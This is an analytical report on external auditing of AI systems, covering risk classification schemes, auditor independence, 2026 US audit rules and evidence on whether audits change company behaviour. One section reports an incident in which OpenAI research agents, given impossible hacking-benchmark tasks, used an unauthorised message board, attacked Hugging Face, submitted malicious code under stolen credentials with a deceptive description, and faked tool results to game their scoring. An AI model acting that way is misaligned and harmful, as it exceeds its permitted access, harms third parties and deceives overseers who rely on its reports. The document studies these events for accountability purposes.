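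Such levels follow a general approach described by Khlaaf, in which developers apply more rigorous methods where more is at stake because they can't measure the failure rate of software as they can for hardware. But Khlaaf also warns that many of these methods, including mathematical proofs that a program is correct, don't transfer well to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An AI regulator could copy the aviation levels quite easily, but it would struggle to find tests for the top level that justify the same confidence.

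US federal agencies use a "high water mark" rule to rate the security needs of their information systems. They rate the potential damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. A public database of medicine doses might rate low for confidentiality, because anyone can read it, but high for integrity, because a changed dose could kill someone. The system is therefore rated high-impact and starts with the strictest set of security controls. Agencies then consider likelihood when they adjust the controls to fit the threats they face.

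Canada's federal government describes the impact levels of automated decision systems by severity but calculates them by adding points. Before a department automates a decision about people, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives a score and one of four levels. Decisions at Level I typically have brief, reversible effects, and those at Level IV have irreversible and perpetual ones. Higher levels require more peer review, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Because the score adds up points from many questions, low answers elsewhere can dilute one very bad answer. A department that reports enough safeguards also gets a 15% reduction in its score. That could move a system with a score of 78% from Level IV, which starts at 76%, to Level III. The maximum rule would be stricter here, because low answers could not offset a very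 bad one.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it classifies systems by listing uses. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes others, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. A provider can't leave the high-risk class just by claiming that failures are rare, though some narrow tasks, such as sorting documents, are exempt. This avoids disputes about probability, but it puts good and bad hiring tools in the same class to start with.

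A high risk classification under the EU AI Act also doesn't guarantee a deep external audit. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Act mostly leaves providers to assess their own high-risk systems and general-purpose models, except for AI that is a safety component of a product or is itself such a product.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "catastrophic risk" for frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

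- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information already public in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

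The definition combines a severity threshold with a weak test of likelihood, since "foreseeable and material" excludes fantasies but doesn't require a number.

People harmed one at a time fall outside this definition. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users in separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold, and giving harmful advice isn't clearly one of the three kinds of conduct. A single death scored 4, the highest rating, on the welfare agency's scale, but under these statutes all 60 may not count at all. The same goes for thousands of people who lose a job or a benefit because of a model's mistakes.

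This gap matters because people have already reported such harms. The Knight essay discusses reports of chatbot users who suffered mental and physical harm, and notes that long conversations can weaken a model's safety training. It criticises making rules by starting from a feared model capability and working out how it could hurt people. It proposes starting from actual harms and looking for the best places to prevent them, which may be outside the model.

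The threshold is defensible because fifty deaths at once could overwhelm the institutions that normally deal with harm, while a single victim's family can sue. But a lawsuit comes after the death, and an auditor who checks only whether a developer has managed catastrophic risk, as the Illinois audit will largely do, has no reason to look for users who are being harmed one by one. A second trigger based on the total number of serious injuries in a year, however many incidents caused them, would cover many of these users.

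### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The case for relying on severity would be weaker if researchers could estimate the probabilities well. Sunstein doubts that anyone can estimate them for the largest questions, such as whether AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years, and asks on what basis someone could choose between 10% and 60%. Researchers have recently tried to estimate probabilities for narrower questions.

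In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 people with excellent forecasting records, about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

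Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by the time the study came out. So the estimate that applied was five times the baseline, and a fivefold error is enough to reverse the order of systems A and B. The study is still useful to an auditor because it identifies a measurable ability that would change the experts' estimates and two safeguards they think would help.

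SaferAI, a French nonprofit, took a more mechanical approach to estimating the risk of cyberattacks in December 2025. It built nine models of different kinds of attack and broke each into steps. Experts, and language models playing the part of experts, then estimated how an AI with a given score on hacking benchmarks would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

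Estimating damage by multiplying four factors makes the reasoning easy to check, since a critic can challenge one step instead of the whole conclusion. But the errors multiply too, so if each factor is twice as high as it should be, the estimated damage is 16 times too high. The benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what real attackers will do.

The UK's National Risk Register avoids such precision by sorting risks into broad bands of likelihood. A 0.01% risk like system A's would share the lowest band with risks several times as likely, but planners score severity separately, so a rare disaster is not overlooked.

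## Who should audit, and how much can they vouch for?

How far outsiders should believe an audit's result depends on what the auditor saw, who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anybody checked the work afterwards.

### Four levels of assurance

Companies can use the word "audit" for both a quick review and a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the two apart. The levels run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification of a whole company.

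| Level | What the auditor covers | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | A lot of information supplied by the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | Less of what the company says, because the auditor sees more non-public material | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
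| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Little enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company says that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might send the product a few thousand such requests and count how many it blocks, but would take the company's word for which version customers use. Around AAL-2, the auditor would also read the internal test reports and ask staff who can switch the filter off. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company hadn't built a special version for the audit or hidden failed tests.

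Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are out of reach both technically and organisationally. One technical obstacle is that an auditor can't confirm from a company's own logs that the logs are complete. Even in the enclave test of Google's model, the testers had to trust Google for part of the software. Organisationally, continuous verification would require giving auditors a lasting right to look almost anywhere in the company.

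An assurance level describes how much the auditor checked, not how safe the company is. The same product could pass at AAL-1 and fail at AAL-2 in the same week because the second auditor found test reports that the first hadn't seen. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true, for example when the developer replaces the model.

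Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing because they assess AI companies. These include METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, where Brundage works. However, the paper concedes that costs rise with each level and that automation will remove only some of them.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick the one that asks the fewest questions, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in India.

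The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Traditionally, each plant hired and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

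- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%, so at least 52% of plants passed when they should have failed. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants they audited later cut their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding better auditors.

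The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A little arithmetic suggests why they might work best together. Let $g$ be the income an auditor expects to lose by reporting honestly, $b$ the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and $L$ the cost to the auditor of being exposed. A purely selfish auditor will lie if

$$g > bL$$

Suppose a contract is worth $2 million a year, and an unfavorable report brings a 50% chance of losing the next three years of work. Then $g$ is $3 million. If an inspector rechecks one audit in ten and catches half of the false ones, $b$ is 0.05, and the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to deter a false report. Few AI auditors could pay that. But if someone other than the audited company picks and pays the auditor, $g$ falls close to zero and a modest penalty is enough.

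The same temptation surely exists in AI auditing, since a frontier developer is a much bigger client than a dye factory. It may even be stronger, because "substantially complied" leaves more room for generous interpretation than a number on a pollution meter.

The remedy is harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure again, but no instrument measures whether a company's board takes risk seriously. Repeat checks would suit the parts of an AI audit that resemble measurement, such as a fixed set of tests that can be rerun on a stored copy of the model. Random assignment also does less good when only a handful of firms are competent to audit a frontier developer. And some auditors depend on a company more for access than for money, so paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't remove their reason to be lenient.

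Central payment looks like the easiest part to adopt. Illinois will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering its new act, and a similar levy could pay auditors whom the state selects. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

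### Who checks the auditor

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations whenever they sign off on a company's books. It mentions Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen is a strange example to use as evidence that reputation keeps auditors honest, because it had a great deal of reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway. The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to register the auditors of public companies, set standards for their work and inspect it.

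In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue for a permanent board that could keep revising its audit methods as the technology changed. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and accounting, where standing bodies do much of this work. They think publishing more standards instead could do harm, because companies would face many inconsistent documents and could ignore most of them.

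A board would also solve the practical problem of auditors who are called independent but are judging their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an auditor who helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope, and then issues a favourable report on them. A customer might read the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of auditors' work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter entry rules.

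A board has serious risks too. It would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. Large audit firms might use it to keep out small ones. If it wrote detailed rules early, it could force auditors to run tests that were no longer informative, although a board can at least repeal a bad rule faster than a legislature can. A sensible early board would focus on conflicts of interest, disclosure of scope, and who reviews the auditor's work, and would say little about which tests to run.

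Private schemes have begun to fill the gap. Desai reports that the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have combined an established examination of a company's internal controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

### The rules at the end of 2026

In the US, only Illinois requires frontier developers to have an audit. Most of the other measures either govern who may call themselves an auditor or rely on promises.

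| Measure | What it does | Who may audit | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit | An auditor with "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer | January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set up state designation of verification organisations and a register of auditors | Registered auditors only, for the audits the law covers | Register due by January 1, 2029 |
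| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | Undecided | A bill could follow in early 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies promise to hire an outside auditor | Undefined | December 31, 2026 |

In Illinois, the developer picks and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each material deviation and recommend improvements, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the methods and information used. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

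Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also get a redacted copy. The developer keeps the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Brundage and colleagues would in some cases give regulators the unredacted report. The developer makes the redactions, and a regulator who sees only the redacted copy can't easily judge them.

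Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for a company large enough to need an audit. Latham & Watkins' detailed account of the act mentions no licence or register for auditors, and no one to recheck their work. This arrangement is close to the old system in the Gujarat experiment, although it adds a public report and a ban on fees that depend on the result.

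Latham & Watkins also expect few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. Developers may not need an Illinois audit for long, because the state can instead accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its agency finds the standards substantially equivalent.

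Neither California nor Virginia requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Xinhua reports that California's laws cover assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. They therefore probably wouldn't cover an academic who tests a chatbot for bias. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to develop standards for verification organisations. An August version of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, would also add light oversight by requiring each designated organisation to report annually to the agency and the legislature.

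Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills. Awkwardly, Illinois developers must engage auditors from January 2028, a year before California's deadline for a register of auditors.

**The White House accord.** On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It set no dates. The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have since agreed to some, which the White House published on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

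- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal safety-monitoring team, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies had four weeks from the announcement to find auditors, in a field with few qualified ones. They also have to hire the auditors a month before the internal standards are due. An auditor could usefully comment on a draft of those standards, but it would then be checking rules it had helped write, which is the conflict Desai warns about.

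Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could in principle set those terms.

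### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents shows how these arrangements work in practice, because METR describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark would score them.

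The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, including how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the bad behaviour. That question was worth asking, and the impossible tasks do seem to have contributed. But the agreement left out the questions that could have embarrassed OpenAI most, such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether the company's safeguards had worked, and whether its own inquiry and planned fixes were sound.

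The agreed period also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

OpenAI covered more of the incident in its own account, which ran to 37 pages compared with the outside investigators' 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators didn't see that account before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their job. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself.

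The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI's later, broader search produced 1,196, including some the investigators already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Checking one record against another is a sound way to test for missing evidence, but OpenAI supplied both records.

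They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They had to accept its assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI says it wiped the earlier messages, and relied on the company's word that they had missed no critical steps. The agents' own accounts were also unreliable. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, though every fake the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

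OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, an internal research prototype, and that neither its own researchers nor the investigators could use it. That is understandable for a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the situation with small changes to see what had caused the behaviour.

Even the analysis depended on OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and its write-ups often adopted the point of view of the agent they described. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR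 found no specific case of the model lying but can't rule it out. A second reading by another developer's model would have been useful, if OpenAI had been willing to let a rival's system process its transcripts.

METR took no payment apart from the free computing credits. OpenAI used its right to redact to limit the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had contained over 100, and to withhold some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes. However, they were allowed to state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without disclosing it. Other auditors should include the same kind of statement, since it reveals no company secrets and lets readers know whether to be suspicious.

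| | OpenAI investigation | AAL-2 audit | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Whether the company's safety claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the act |
| **Access** | Data that OpenAI supplied, plus interviews | More non-public material than in current practice | All materials "reasonably necessary" |
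| **Payment** | None, apart from about $400,000 in credits | Disclosed, preferably through a model that reduces dependence | From the developer, whatever the result |
| **Publication** | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Public version may have redactions, but the company's board sees everything | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

The investigation gave no verdict against a standard, so strictly it has no assurance level. In scope and reliance on the company, it was closest to AAL-1. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, so in that respect the investigation went deeper than many audits would.

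An Illinois audit would be broader, and its assessment of internal controls might cover some of the questions that OpenAI's agreement excluded. But it tests compliance with an act about catastrophic risk, and an auditor could complete it without reconstructing any particular incident. Goyal and colleagues point out that the hack didn't even trigger California's duty to report serious incidents, because the state defines such incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

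Annual audits therefore need to be supplemented by investigations that start when something goes wrong. METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI's terms and said investigators should have the access and editorial independence of US air-crash investigators, required by law if necessary after a sufficiently severe incident. The comparison fits on editorial independence, because airlines can't delete passages from crash reports.

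### Evaluators who stay

Six days was short for a case this complicated, and the investigators' understanding changed a lot between visits. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, would know where the logs are and whom to ask before anything went wrong. A METR employee found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring after three weeks on site, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators.

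The objection is that people who share an office with a company's staff come to see things as the staff do, and can't easily publish something that would end the arrangement. METR's report gives some direct evidence of this pressure, even after a brief visit. Its investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. I expect the pressure would be stronger on someone who had been there for a year.

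Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Given their results on access, the right choice depends on the question. Many outsiders suit a fairness audit, where they can check one another, but a search for deception is better suited to a few vetted evaluators because a developer is more likely to show them the model's internals.

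The work could also be split between embedded evaluators, who look for problems and make sure the company preserves the evidence, and a separate off-site auditor, who reaches the verdict. The US nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at power plants, but they work for the regulator and must move on after a fixed number of years. An AI evaluator who stays at a developer's invitation has neither protection. A contract could provide some of this protection by fixing the length of the stay in advance, guaranteeing a right to publish, and requiring the developer to give public reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

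## Do external audits change what companies do?

A company can ignore an audit report even if the auditor had deep access and no conflicts of interest. To find out whether audits work, researchers have to check what companies did differently afterwards. The available studies cover frontier models, face analysis and hiring software, and their results vary a lot.

### Most findings about frontier models got no public response

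Stephen Casper, who led the earlier paper on black-box access, examined this question with three co-authors in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and found 1,120 distinct findings in them. Many of these reports are evaluations, not audits against a stated standard, but they raise the same question about what the company does next. The team then narrowed the findings down:

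1. They kept adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, based on evidence, that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. That left 211.
2. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance. That left 179.
3. They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding.

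Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response. The other 154, or 86.0%, did not.

Using the developers' own frameworks was sensible because it makes it harder for a company to object that a finding was about something it never considered dangerous. But the study defines a response strictly. Suppose an evaluator shows that a chatbot will explain how to make a toxin, and a week later the company blocks the topic and announces "improved safeguards" without mentioning the evaluator. The study would count this as no response, although the company fixed the problem.

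Companies have reasons to fix problems quietly. Describing a new safeguard in detail can help people get around it, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company missed something. They may also fix some problems before the findings are public. The UK's AI Security Institute wants enough testing time to report its results to developers before they release a model, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

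If companies quietly fixed a share $h$ of the 154 findings, the true response rate is

$$\frac{25 + 154h}{179}$$

This is 14% if $h$ is zero and 57% if $h$ is one half. The study's data can't distinguish these cases. The study is better evidence about what outsiders can verify, and its result on that question is quite bad. Accountability requires a company to give an answer that others can judge, so a silent fix may protect users without making the company accountable. The fix may also be incomplete, and nobody outside would know to test it.

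Governments did little more. The Belfer Center team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades* (2018), an older audit, had much more visible effects. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

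The original tests took place in May 2017. That December, the auditors sent each company a copy of the paper that didn't name any of the companies, which gave them time to respond before publication in February 2018. IBM released a new version about two months after receiving the paper, and the other two took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap in error rates between the group each product handled worst and the group it handled best.

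| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so they didn't close the gap by making the products worse for everyone else.

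Amazon and Kairos performed in 2018 much like the named companies had in 2017. This suggests that the audit caused the named companies' improvement, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too. The auditors also didn't choose the named companies at random. The best additional evidence that the audit had an effect is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

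Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several rivals at once made a difference, because once one company reacts, the others look bad if they don't. Their retest also gave the public a figure other than IBM's own. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, counting only the answers its software was at least 99% confident in. The retest found an error rate of 16.97%.

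The improvement was also narrow. A 2019 NIST study examined 189 algorithms for other face-recognition tasks. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A company can therefore fix what an auditor measured while related products stay biased. IBM's response also created a consent problem, because the company diversified its training data with Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to this use.

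### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. Auditors report an impact ratio for each race and sex group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group.

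For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues say they can't tell how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a tool's ranking the same weight as a recruiter's opinion is exempt. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each decides for itself whether the law applies to it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

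Employers also have a financial reason to stay quiet. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation. An audit that shows discrimination could cost them much more under federal law. Enforcement depends on complaints, but applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. At the time of the study, the researchers knew of no complaints.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits were published in the first six months. More appeared later, and by early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software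 may fall outside the law, so the 2% isn't a compliance rate. But it is hard to believe that only about ten of these companies were using a tool the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. Risk Template's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city department responsible for enforcement had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office says the department had particular trouble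 when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If the department starts looking for violations without waiting for complaints, more employers will probably post audits.

That still wouldn't show that hiring had become fairer. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using a biased tool. Its supporters hoped applicants would put pressure on employers by avoiding those with bad results, but few applicants can see the results. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime", partly because it doesn't clearly define key terms.

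### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to decide whether they are covered. Since 2024, it has required annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. These are services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission formally decides which ones qualify.

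The Act also requires companies to respond to auditors' recommendations. Under Article 37, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it has to give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It later publishes the audit and its response, although it can remove confidential material. The Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the Act.

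If an auditor recommended that a video platform test whether its recommendation system promotes posts about self-harm to teenagers, the platform could refuse, but readers could see both the recommendation and the refusal. For most of the frontier findings in the Belfer Center study, nobody outside the company can tell whether it fixed the problem, disagreed with the finding or never read the report.

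The effect of these audits is difficult to measure. The law covers every platform above the threshold, so the only platforms available for comparison that have no duty to be audited are much smaller. The audits also started at about the same time as other new duties, such as assessing risks to the public and answering to the Commission. If a platform changed its recommendation system in 2025, the audit or any of these other duties might have been the reason. The companies' replies are good evidence of what they promised, but an auditor would have to test the systems again to find out what the companies did.

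The platforms also pay their own auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat traditionally did.

### Which audits lead to action

Birhane and colleagues compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that journalists' audits had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two nonprofit news organisations, contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients.

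Civil society groups often succeeded by going to court. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained an order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, legal work by the nonprofit Foxglove helped lead the government to withdraw its exam-grading algorithm. Regulators can impose penalties themselves, as the UK's data protection regulator did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

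The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and researchers rarely demanded a particular change when they presented their findings. Only 14% of the academic papers that audited products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability" in their abstracts. The effects of audits by consultancies that companies had hired were mostly unclear or unstated.

The HireVue case shows how easily people can give an audit too much credit. HireVue announced the results of ORCAA's audit and the end of its facial analysis at around the same time, but Birhane and colleagues point out that the company made changes only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue had also commissioned the audit and set its scope, and critics accused it of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

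The comparison doesn't measure how often audits succeed. Outside academia, the researchers looked at prominent organisations, and journalists and campaigners become prominent partly through their successes. Nobody counted the investigations that companies ignored. A consultancy may also persuade a client to drop a bad product in a confidential meeting that never appears in any survey.

Their more useful conclusion is that an audit's goals, target and communication matter more than its timing or the type of auditor. An audit that names a product and lists what its owner should change is harder to ignore than one about an industry's general tendencies. The table compares the four main cases on this and other features.

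| | Named target and public result | Duty to respond | Later test by an outsider | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender Shades** | Yes | No | Yes, on the same photographs | None |
| **Local Law 144** | Only if the employer posts a summary | No duty to fix bias | New audit each year | For a missing audit or notice, but not for bias |
| **Digital Services Act** | Yes, with some material removed | Yes, in writing | New audit each year | Fines for breaching the Act |
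| **Frontier findings in the Belfer Center study** | Yes | Usually none | No general requirement | Usually none |

Publicity and a named target aren't enough to make companies act. The 179 frontier findings had both, and only 14% got a documented response, while all three companies in Gender Shades released better products. One likely reason is that Gender Shades scored rival companies on the same simple measure, so the results were easy to report and compare. Findings about frontier models are often harder to compare because evaluators use different tests on different versions. The problems may also be harder to fix. IBM could collect more photographs of darker-skinned women, but nobody knows how to reliably stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

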